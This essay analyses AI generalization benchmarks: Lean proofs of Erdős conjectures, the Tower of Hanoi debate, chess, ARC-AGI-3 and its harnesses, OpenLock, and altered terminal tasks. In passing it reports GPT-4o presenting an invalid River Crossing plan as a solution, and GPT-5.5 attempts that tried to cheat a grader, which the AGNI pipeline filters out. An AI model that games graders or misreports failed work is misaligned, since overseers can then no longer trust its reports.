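A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A separate program confirms that the proof concerns exactly the original Lean statement and adds no assumptions, so nobody has to trust the model or its developer to know that the proof is valid. The Lean statement could still misrepresent Erdős's question. Volunteers and Google DeepMind had already written 50 of the statements, and Bloom reviewed the 18 that Epoch produced with AI.

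Epoch gave five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but Epoch excluded that result because the attempt cost $405 at Astra's actual prices. Epoch then ran more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different software around the model. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra solved five conjectures.

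| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of two have this property, so four numbers can be 1, 2, 4 and 8, where the largest is half of 2⁴. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before Astra had brought it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if *n* is large enough.

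Requiring Lean makes the results trustworthy but makes the task harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model disproved earlier in 2026. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on. A model could therefore find a correct argument for one of the 68 conjectures and still run out of money before translating it into Lean, so a score of two may understate its mathematical ability.

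More solutions soon followed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs solved many of them at once. AI can therefore solve more of the conjectures than Astra did in Epoch's tests, but these results can't be compared with the benchmark scores, which came from a single attempt with a fixed budget.

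Adamczewski and Bloom summarize several objections that the mathematician Terence Tao has raised to judging AI by such announcements. Companies announce successes but not failures, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. They often don't disclose what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement of ten solved problems illustrates the first objection. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that the company put the cost of finding the ten solutions at roughly $2,000 and published a Lean proof for each. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success, but in the quoted remark he didn't say how many.

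No benchmark can fully answer the objection about existing literature, because even when a problem was open, experts may need time to work out how much of its solution is new. Bloom expects solutions to his chosen problems to contain important new ideas, since most of the problems have attracted decades of attention, but he acknowledges that some may have surprisingly simple solutions. On a first look, Astra's six disproofs of Problem 74 appear to contain three distinct arguments, which would mean that the model did not depend on a single approach.

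The evidence from mathematics therefore supports a fairly strong claim about Astra's ability but a weaker one about its reliability. Astra can solve some problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, and anyone with the right software can check the proofs. It still failed to solve 66 of the 68 conjectures under the fixed budget.

### Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles that get longer

In June 2025, a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that reasoning models fail completely once a problem becomes complex enough. The models it tested are now old, but the dispute over what their failures meant is still useful. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) describe the experiment in detail in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* before criticizing its conclusion.

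The Apple team used four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, coloured pieces must swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The team compared reasoning models with similar ordinary models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. The prompt contained all the rules, the models could not run code, and a simulator checked every move.

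The results fell into three ranges of difficulty. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on moderately difficult puzzles. On the hardest ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

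It helps to count the moves in Tower of Hanoi. To move *n* discs, a player moves the *n* − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1,

and since one disc takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Seven discs take 127 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the procedure stays the same. The puzzle therefore mostly tests whether a model can carry out a known procedure for a long time without a mistake. When the Apple team supplied the procedure in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of discs.

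Khan and colleagues reply that the models reached their output limit. They estimate that each move takes about eight tokens, so 13 discs would need about 65,500 tokens, more than the 64,000 that a typical model could produce. However, this does not explain the failures with fewer discs. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, a commentary by the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, reports that Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc one. By the same estimate, the moves for eight discs take only about 2,000 tokens. Even with another 20,000 for the chain of thought, Claude would have been far below the limit.

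Small errors also accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it completes *m* moves without an error with probability *p*ᵐ. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete the 13-disc puzzle only about 44% of the time. An eight-disc solution is about twice as long as a seven-disc one, so at a constant error rate the eight-disc success rate should be roughly the square of the seven-disc rate. If Claude solved seven discs 75% of the time, for example, it should have solved eight about 56% of the time. Claude's decline was more sudden than this gradual pattern, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

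Another criticism applies only to River Crossing. Khan and colleagues note that a 2025 reply by Lawsen found that some of the test puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, so a model asked for a list of moves can only fail. This makes the River Crossing results unreliable for the harder puzzles, but it doesn't affect Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

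In the most practical reply, Khan and colleagues gave River Crossing to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with and without tools. Without tools, it failed with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and sometimes declared this solvable puzzle logically impossible. When it could run Python, it solved the puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first plan failed in its own simulation, so it switched to another and tested that. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tool but ran a flawed plan and presented the invalid result as a solution. These few case studies are weak evidence of how often either model would succeed, but they show that a model that can't reliably track hundreds of moves in text may still be able to write a program that does.

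Marcus accepts that many people would also make mistakes with eight discs, but argues that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, and that AGI should combine this reliability with human adaptability. Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author of the Apple paper, told him that the paper's argument does not assume that humans have no limits. It relies on the models' failure to benefit when given the procedure. But a tired person who knows the procedure may also lose track halfway through, so this result is better evidence of unreliable execution than of an inability to reason.

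Later models soon did better, at least in individual trials. Readers who commented on Marcus's article reported a correct eight-disc solution from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also supplied code, and a nine-disc solution from another chatbot. These single successes don't establish a success rate, but they are evidence against a fixed limit of eight discs for language models. Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of novelty, because programs that solve it are widely available online.

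### Chess positions that nobody has played

Chess allows a more direct test of unfamiliarity, because its rules stay the same however strange the position is. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, first released in January 2026, graded positions by how likely a model was to have encountered something similar in training. They built three groups of 500:

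- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Intermediate positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not appear in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions came from placing the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move without tools. A strong chess program then measured how much value the move lost, in hundredths of a pawn. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and assigned that loss to any illegal move.

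The table shows the percentage of replies that contained no legal move. The researchers read GPT-5's moves in a slightly different notation than the other two models' moves.

| Model and setting | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
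| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |

With little or no reasoning, all three models broke the rules in more than half of the unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their best evidence of poor generalization, because someone who knows the rules should need more time in a strange position but should still follow them. They cite a study in which expert and novice players detected checks more slowly in an unfamiliar notation, but their error rates stayed below 1%. However, Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on the positions they gave the models.

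The player to move was also in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, which made legal moves harder to find. A player in check may only make a move that ends the check, so most moves that would normally be legal are not allowed. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions with a check but only 0.9% of those without one, so positions with a check accounted for almost all of its remaining illegal moves. Claude's rate of illegal moves in unfamiliar positions was 72.0%, but 40% of its replies to them reached a token limit that the researchers had set. Without those replies, the rate was 54.3%.

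Reasoning helped in every group, but Pleiss and colleagues emphasize that it widened the relative gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions. GPT-5's average loss in unfamiliar positions was about 16 times its loss in familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times with moderate reasoning. They suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorized.

The numbers don't support such a broad conclusion. With minimal reasoning, the average loss works out at roughly 51 in familiar positions and 846 in unfamiliar ones. With moderate reasoning, it was about 12 and 299. The absolute gap therefore shrank from about 795 to 287, and the ratio grew because GPT-5 had become so accurate in familiar positions. The ratio also depends on how illegal moves are scored. When the analysis used the other notation and counted only legal moves, the loss was about 20 times as high in unfamiliar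 positions at both levels of reasoning. That comparison is limited because GPT-5 with minimal reasoning found a legal move in only about a third of the unfamiliar positions. Still, it suggests that reasoning improved play in both groups by a similar proportion.

GPT-5 still played poorly in unfamiliar chess positions. Even with moderate reasoning, it lost the equivalent of about three pawns per move, although it wrote nearly 17,000 tokens on each position, about five times as many as for a familiar one. Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar positions being harder, and a test with human players on the same boards would show how much.

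### Generalizing from a single example

People and models can also differ in how much they infer from very little information. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared the two on the number game, an established psychology task. The player sees one or more numbers that belong to a hidden concept, such as the even numbers, and judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to it. The researchers took human answers from an existing dataset and gave the same 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

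When the only example was 15, people tended to accept numbers close to 15 and some that shared a rule with it, such as other multiples of five, while the model mostly accepted only 15. With three or four examples, the model picked up the rules and answered more like people.

Bazigaran and Sohn explain the difference with Bayes' rule, which weighs each possible concept by how plausible it was beforehand and how probable it makes the examples. If the examples are drawn at random from a concept with *m* members, each has a probability of 1/*m*, so among concepts that contain all the examples, smaller ones make them more probable. The numbers 2 and 8 together have a probability of 1/36 under "powers of two from 2 to 64", which has six members, but 1/2,500 under "even numbers", which has 50. If 15 is the only example, the concept containing only 15 gives it a probability of 1. People seem to consider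 prior plausibility as well and to average over several concepts, which leads them to accept other numbers. The model's answers fitted a calculation that ignored prior plausibility and chose the concept that made the examples most probable.

The model's caution was unlike human behaviour, but it wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the number game has no correct answers. The experiment also used prompts that required direct yes-or-no answers, and o1-mini is far weaker than current models. The results are evidence that a reasoning model can fail to share human assumptions about which concepts are natural, and weaker evidence that current models can't generalize from one example. Human assumptions about concepts matter when the solver must guess an unstated rule, but much less in a Lean proof, where everything relevant is explicit.

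### What could reconcile the evidence

The age of the models explains part of the contrast. The Apple team tested models from early 2025, and Pleiss and colleagues tested GPT-5 in September and October of that year. GPT-5 Pro, a version from the same generation with more resources, solved only 13% of Tier 4, so it was also far behind Astra in mathematics. The Claude and Gemini models that scored low in chess are newer, but their reasoning was turned off or set to its minimum. Neither experiment shows how Astra would do on a long puzzle or a random chessboard.

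Tools and feedback probably matter as well. In Lean, an invalid step produces an error message, so the agent can fix it and continue, whereas an illegal move in the chess study ended the attempt with the worst possible score. Astra may well have written many invalid steps during the 15 hours it spent on Problem 74, but Lean would have rejected them. If a program rejected illegal moves, a chess agent would never play one, although it might still play badly. The illegal moves are therefore a serious warning for tasks where nothing checks an action before it takes effect, but less so for tasks with a reliable checker.

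Repeated attempts solve few additional problems. Extra attempts and larger budgets raised Astra's total on the Erdős conjectures from two to five, but another 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved ones solved none of them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports a similar result for earlier models. In that study, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run of any model had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. Access to relevant information seems to have helped more than repetition did.

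Developers can use checkable answers to train models in mathematics. Programs can check chess and Tower of Hanoi just as easily, but a model's performance depends on whether developers have trained it extensively on that kind of task. A model that is strong in one checkable field may also be weaker in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored below Claude Fable 5.1 on the corresponding index for software engineering.

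The problems also differ in how much earlier knowledge still applies. An Erdős conjecture may be unsolved, but it uses familiar concepts, and decades of papers describe methods that might work on it. In Epoch's tests, the agents could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A random chess position has no such literature, and it mostly lacks the usual patterns of pawns and pieces, which also guide strong human players. A model may therefore be very good at combining known methods to reach a new result but poor at working out a simple position from the rules alone.

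These explanations predict different experimental results. If the age of the model explains most of the contrast, Astra should play nearly as well on random boards as on familiar ones, even without tools. If feedback matters most, giving GPT-5 a program that rejects illegal moves and lets it test its plans should close much of the gap. If the main problem is a lack of relevant precedents, a gap in move quality should remain in both cases. Pleiss and colleagues also suggest two controls, giving the model a list of legal moves to choose from and testing a group of human players. These would help separate knowledge of the rules from the difficulty of the positions.

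## Environments whose rules must be discovered

In a chess position or a Lean proof, the solver knows which steps are allowed before it starts. When the rules aren't given, it has to act to learn them, and some actions are worth taking only for the information they give. A robot whose dishwasher door won't open might press the child-lock button. If the door then opens, the lock was the cause, and if it doesn't, the robot can check whether a chair is blocking the door. The robot would learn much less by pulling harder, because the door would probably stay shut whether the lock or a chair was the cause.

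The solver tries an action, watches the effect and forms a hypothesis about the rule behind it. It then needs to test the hypothesis with an action whose result would differ if the hypothesis were wrong. It may also have to infer the goal. Once it has workable rules, it can use them to plan, and it should carry them into the next situation instead of starting over. *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical report on the benchmark of games without instructions, divides these demands into exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Strong models now do well on the earlier ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tests, in which the solver infers a rule from a few finished examples and cannot experiment. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3.

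### A game from the player's side

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing happens until the player acts. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The designers assume only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that they can collide and that some pursue goals.

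ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game, tu93, as maze-like, with guards and moving patrols. A new player knows none of this. They see coloured shapes and have to press a key to find out which shape, if any, they control. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study in which people thought aloud as they played, recorded a participant who identified a green location in tu93 as a likely goal before first reaching it. Players can test such a guess by going to the location, and they learn the rules for guards and patrols in the same way, by acting and seeing what happens.

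Guesses can also be wrong. In a game called BP35, a participant mistook something on the screen for a teleporting pipe like those in the Mario games, then rejected the idea and tried another route. In SC25, a participant predicted that a yellow pattern would cause teleportation, tested the prediction and was right. People evidently draw on their experience of video games, although the designers tried to avoid similarities with existing games.

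GPT-6 Astra worked similarly when ARC Prize ran it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. In tu93, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

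### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Each person came for a 90-minute session and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they solved. They got no instructions, had one attempt at each game and were asked to finish within about 20 minutes. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

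The often-repeated statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people in ten solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

To set the baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they used and takes the upper median, which is the third-best result when four or five people finished. The baseline therefore excludes people who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because it was disputing its own model's low score. But an average well below 100% is plausible, because a level that a person doesn't finish scores zero.

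### Scoring by number of actions

If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the agent used, the agent's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

If the human baseline is 20 actions and an agent needs 40, h/a is 0.5 and the score is 0.5² = 0.25. Without the square, the score would be 0.5, which ARC Prize considered too generous to agents that try things at random. To save money, official runs stop when an agent has used five times the baseline on a level, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%.

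Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. If the agent completes *k* levels, its score for the game is

E = min[(1 + … + k) / (1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + … + n)],

where every uncompleted level has S = 0. The total score is the average over all games. The technical report uses a game with five levels as its example, so the weights add up to 15. The agent that always needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25% if it completes all five levels. If it gets stuck after the third, it scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%. An agent that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. Most games are longer than this, since *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game.

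The first term in the formula for E prevents an agent from making up for missing levels with speed on the others. Speed on one completed level can still make up for slowness on another, because a level score can exceed 100%. The report's text gives the limit as 115%, but the formula squares 1.15, which allows about 132%. An agent can therefore score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level.

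The score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent can compute for any length of time between moves without losing credit. This fits Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, since the score measures how much experience the agent needed, but an agent can earn a high score while using a great deal of computation.

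### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

For its official scores, ARC Prize uses a "semi-private" set of 55 games, which it doesn't publish but has to show to the companies' models over the internet. Another 55 games are fully private and reserved for its competition. Both sets are harder than the public games and deliberately different from them, so practice on the public games should help less. For the first four scores below, every company's model ran in the same type of minimal harness. For the last, the model ran in a harness that uses its company's own method of managing context, the text a model can see when it chooses its next action.

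| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Minimal | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Minimal | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Minimal | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Company's own context management | 99.9% |

The March score comes from the technical report's April revision. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The model might have scored higher than 30.16% at its maximum reasoning setting, but ARC Prize had time to test it only at "high". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model translated tasks into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections by itself. The ARC Prize team attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which helped it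 explore and plan.

Astra went further by choosing which notes to keep between moves and writing them in a compact shorthand of its own. In one game, its notes listed the lengths of several mechanisms, the grid coordinates of each one's control, and the order in which it planned to adjust them. These notes are fairly direct evidence that it had built a model of the game, because random exploration would not produce them.

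With OpenAI's context management and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more actions than people even in the games it solved, which proved wrong for the strongest models. ARC Prize now sees a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a strong model generally plays about as efficiently as people once it has understood the rules. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

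### Why the harness made such a difference

ARC Prize calls the minimal harness the Standard harness. After each move, the model sees the new grid as text and replies with an action and any notes it wants to keep. The harness passes these visible replies to the next turn but discards the model's private reasoning. The version that OpenAI examined in July also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most about 42 grids. People need around 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, so the harness could delete the start of a level before the model finished it.

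The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, changes both. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it condenses the earlier part instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses both features in ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex. When the company tested them on GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Since the public games are easier, the 38.3% can't be compared with Opus 5's official 30.16%.

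ARC Prize then ran Astra in both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off, far above its score with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning has to put its working in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, much of Astra's trouble in the Standard harness came from losing earlier results.

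ARC Prize originally objected to special harnesses because they add human insight into a particular set of games. In early tests, researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize's objection hardly applies to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategies for the games and raised Astra's score across the unpublished set.

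The better argument for the Standard harness is that every model gets the same interface, so a difference in scores reflects the models more than the software around them. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

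Even a shared interface may not suit every company's models equally. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's model through an older connection that lacked some features. If so, the connection may account for part of Opus 5's lead over Sol in July. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the Provider Adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says that it relies on documented features that any developer can use. Both may be partly right, since anyone can run Astra this way but a rival can't run its own model through OpenAI's service.

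The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers had no notepad but could remember their thinking from one move to the next. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, provided it doesn't favour any of them. ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores.

### Conclusions from the scores

OpenAI claims in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". At the press conference, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected people to look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science. ARC Prize considers Astra a major step toward generalization but does not claim that it is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules, definite goals and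 no element of chance, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

Scores also improved so quickly that there is some doubt about how new the games were to the later models. As with ARC's earlier puzzles, a developer could train a model on similar games without seeing the private ones. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this with Astra, but outsiders can't rule it out. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that Astra can discover the rules of small grid games than that it can discover rules in any unfamiliar setting.

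Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, lists scores of 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon. The list omits the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the new scores are probably comparable with that result rather than with the 62.7%. Many smaller models still barely make progress. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%.

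ARC-AGI-3 can therefore no longer distinguish between the best models when they use their own context management. As of September, ARC Prize was considering what its next tests should measure, including whether AI can improve itself and innovate without a fixed goal.

### Carrying a discovery into a new environment

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent carries rules from one level of a game to the next, but the games are designed to have little in common. People can also recognize a familiar pattern of cause and effect in something that looks unfamiliar. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this, using OpenLock, an experiment introduced in 2018 to compare people with reinforcement learning agents.

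The OpenLock environment contains seven levers and a locked door. In each attempt, the player pushes two levers and then tries the door. Three combinations open it, and the player has 30 attempts to find them all. Some versions have a "common cause" structure, in which one lever unlocks three others, any of which then releases the door. Others have a "common effect" structure, in which any of three levers unlocks the same fourth lever, which releases the door. In both structures, the remaining levers do nothing. There are 42 ways to push two different levers in order. A player who tried them at random without repeats would need about 11 attempts on average to find one solution and about 32 to find all three.

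The researchers ran GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 about 30 times on each structure and compared the results with those of 80 people from the 2018 study. Within a single environment, the models did at least as well as people when they received everything as text. People found all three solutions 65% of the time and used 20.7 attempts on average. Gemini always succeeded and averaged 9.1 attempts. GPT-5.2 and Claude each averaged about 15.8, while DeepSeek's 19.4 was not significantly different from the human average.

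Images mostly made the models perform worse. DeepSeek wasn't tested because it couldn't process images in this setup. Adding images to the text raised GPT-5.2's average from 15.8 attempts to 24.1 and Gemini's from 9.1 to 10.4, but didn't significantly change Claude's. With images alone, GPT-5.2 found all three solutions in only 38.7% of common-cause environments and 10.3% of common-effect ones, compared with 100% and 66.7% in text. Claude also did worse with images alone, but Gemini still solved every environment. The models received the ARC-AGI-3 grids as text, so a high score there is no evidence that a model could discover the same rules through a camera.

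In the second experiment, the models had to use what they knew about an earlier environment. The researchers gave them a written list of its three solutions and then put them in a new environment with the same structure but a different arrangement of levers. The table shows the average number of attempts needed to find all three solutions.

| | Without earlier environment | With earlier environment | Change |
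|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | −18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +10% |

Among the models, only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant. With earlier experience, people found their first solution in the new environment after 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0, but no model found its first solution significantly faster. Gemini and DeepSeek benefited only after finding one solution. Gemini then needed 1.1 attempts, almost the minimum, to find the second, down from 3.3. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people use an abstract structure to guide their search from the start, whereas models must find one solution before they can connect that structure to the new levers.

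The experiment's design may explain part of this contrast. Gemini needed only about 4.8 attempts to find its first solution without an earlier example, slightly fewer than people needed with one, so it had less room to improve. That doesn't explain Claude's result, because Claude needed about 7.2 attempts without an example and still showed no significant gain on the first solution. People had also played through an earlier environment themselves, while the models only read its solutions, so some of the human gain may have come from practice with the task rather than from knowing the structure. Testing both groups with an earlier environment of the opposite structure would help separate these effects.

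Xiang and colleagues describe the gap between people and models as qualitative, not a matter of scale or data. Testing four models that are all weaker than Astra can't establish that, especially since the experiment didn't vary model size or training data. The results show that a model can work out one environment faster than people and still fail to use that knowledge at the start of the next.

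## Familiar environments that change without warning

When a familiar environment changes without warning, an agent gets no cue that there is something to learn, unlike a player who meets a new set of levers. Singh and colleagues, whose definition of environmental novelty covers such changes, measured how well agents recover from them in a computer terminal.

### Building a task that breaks an assumption

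The AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) pipeline starts from successful runs. GPT-5.5 attempts an ordinary terminal task eight times, and the pipeline drops the task if every attempt fails. In a separate step, GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them. For example, an agent that saves its report in /workspace assumes that the folder is writable, even if the instructions don't say so.

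The pipeline next looks for a small change that makes the assumption false. A change can affect what the agent sees, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do or how the system responds to its commands. For example, making /workspace read-only takes away a permission. GPT-5.5 writes the altered environment and a solution that works in it, such as restoring write access before saving the report. The instructions and the grading program stay the same, and the agent gets no notice of the change.

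Each altered task then has to pass several checks. The new solution must succeed, to show that the task is still solvable, and the original solution must fail, to show that the change matters. GPT-5.5 must also solve the task at least once in eight fresh attempts. It then reviews those attempts step by step, and the pipeline rejects the task if any success did not involve adapting to the change or if GPT-5.5 tried to cheat the grader in any attempt. Singh and colleagues selected 345 pairs of original and altered tasks for testing: 140 from the Endless Terminals collection, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2.

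In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, which agents usually do with the standard command nohup. In the altered environment, the system finds a fake nohup before the real one, and the fake one does not launch the server. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini read the log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. In another run, the same model kept trying commands that used nohup and never got the server working.

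### How much performance the models lost

Singh and colleagues compare a model's single-attempt success rate under three conditions: in the original environment (P_base), in the altered one (P_novel), and in the altered one when the instructions describe the change but not how to deal with it (P_disc). From these they calculate

adaptation gap = P_base − P_novel,

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel,

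recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap.

Suppose a model's success rate is 90% before a change and 60% after it, but 81% after it if the model knows about the change in advance. The adaptation gap is then 30 points, the disclosure gain is 21 points, and the recovery fraction is 70%.

Seven models attempted each task five times in the same harness. The table shows their results on Endless Terminals. The last column is the gap divided by the original success rate.

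| Model | Original | Altered | Gap (points) | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 63% |
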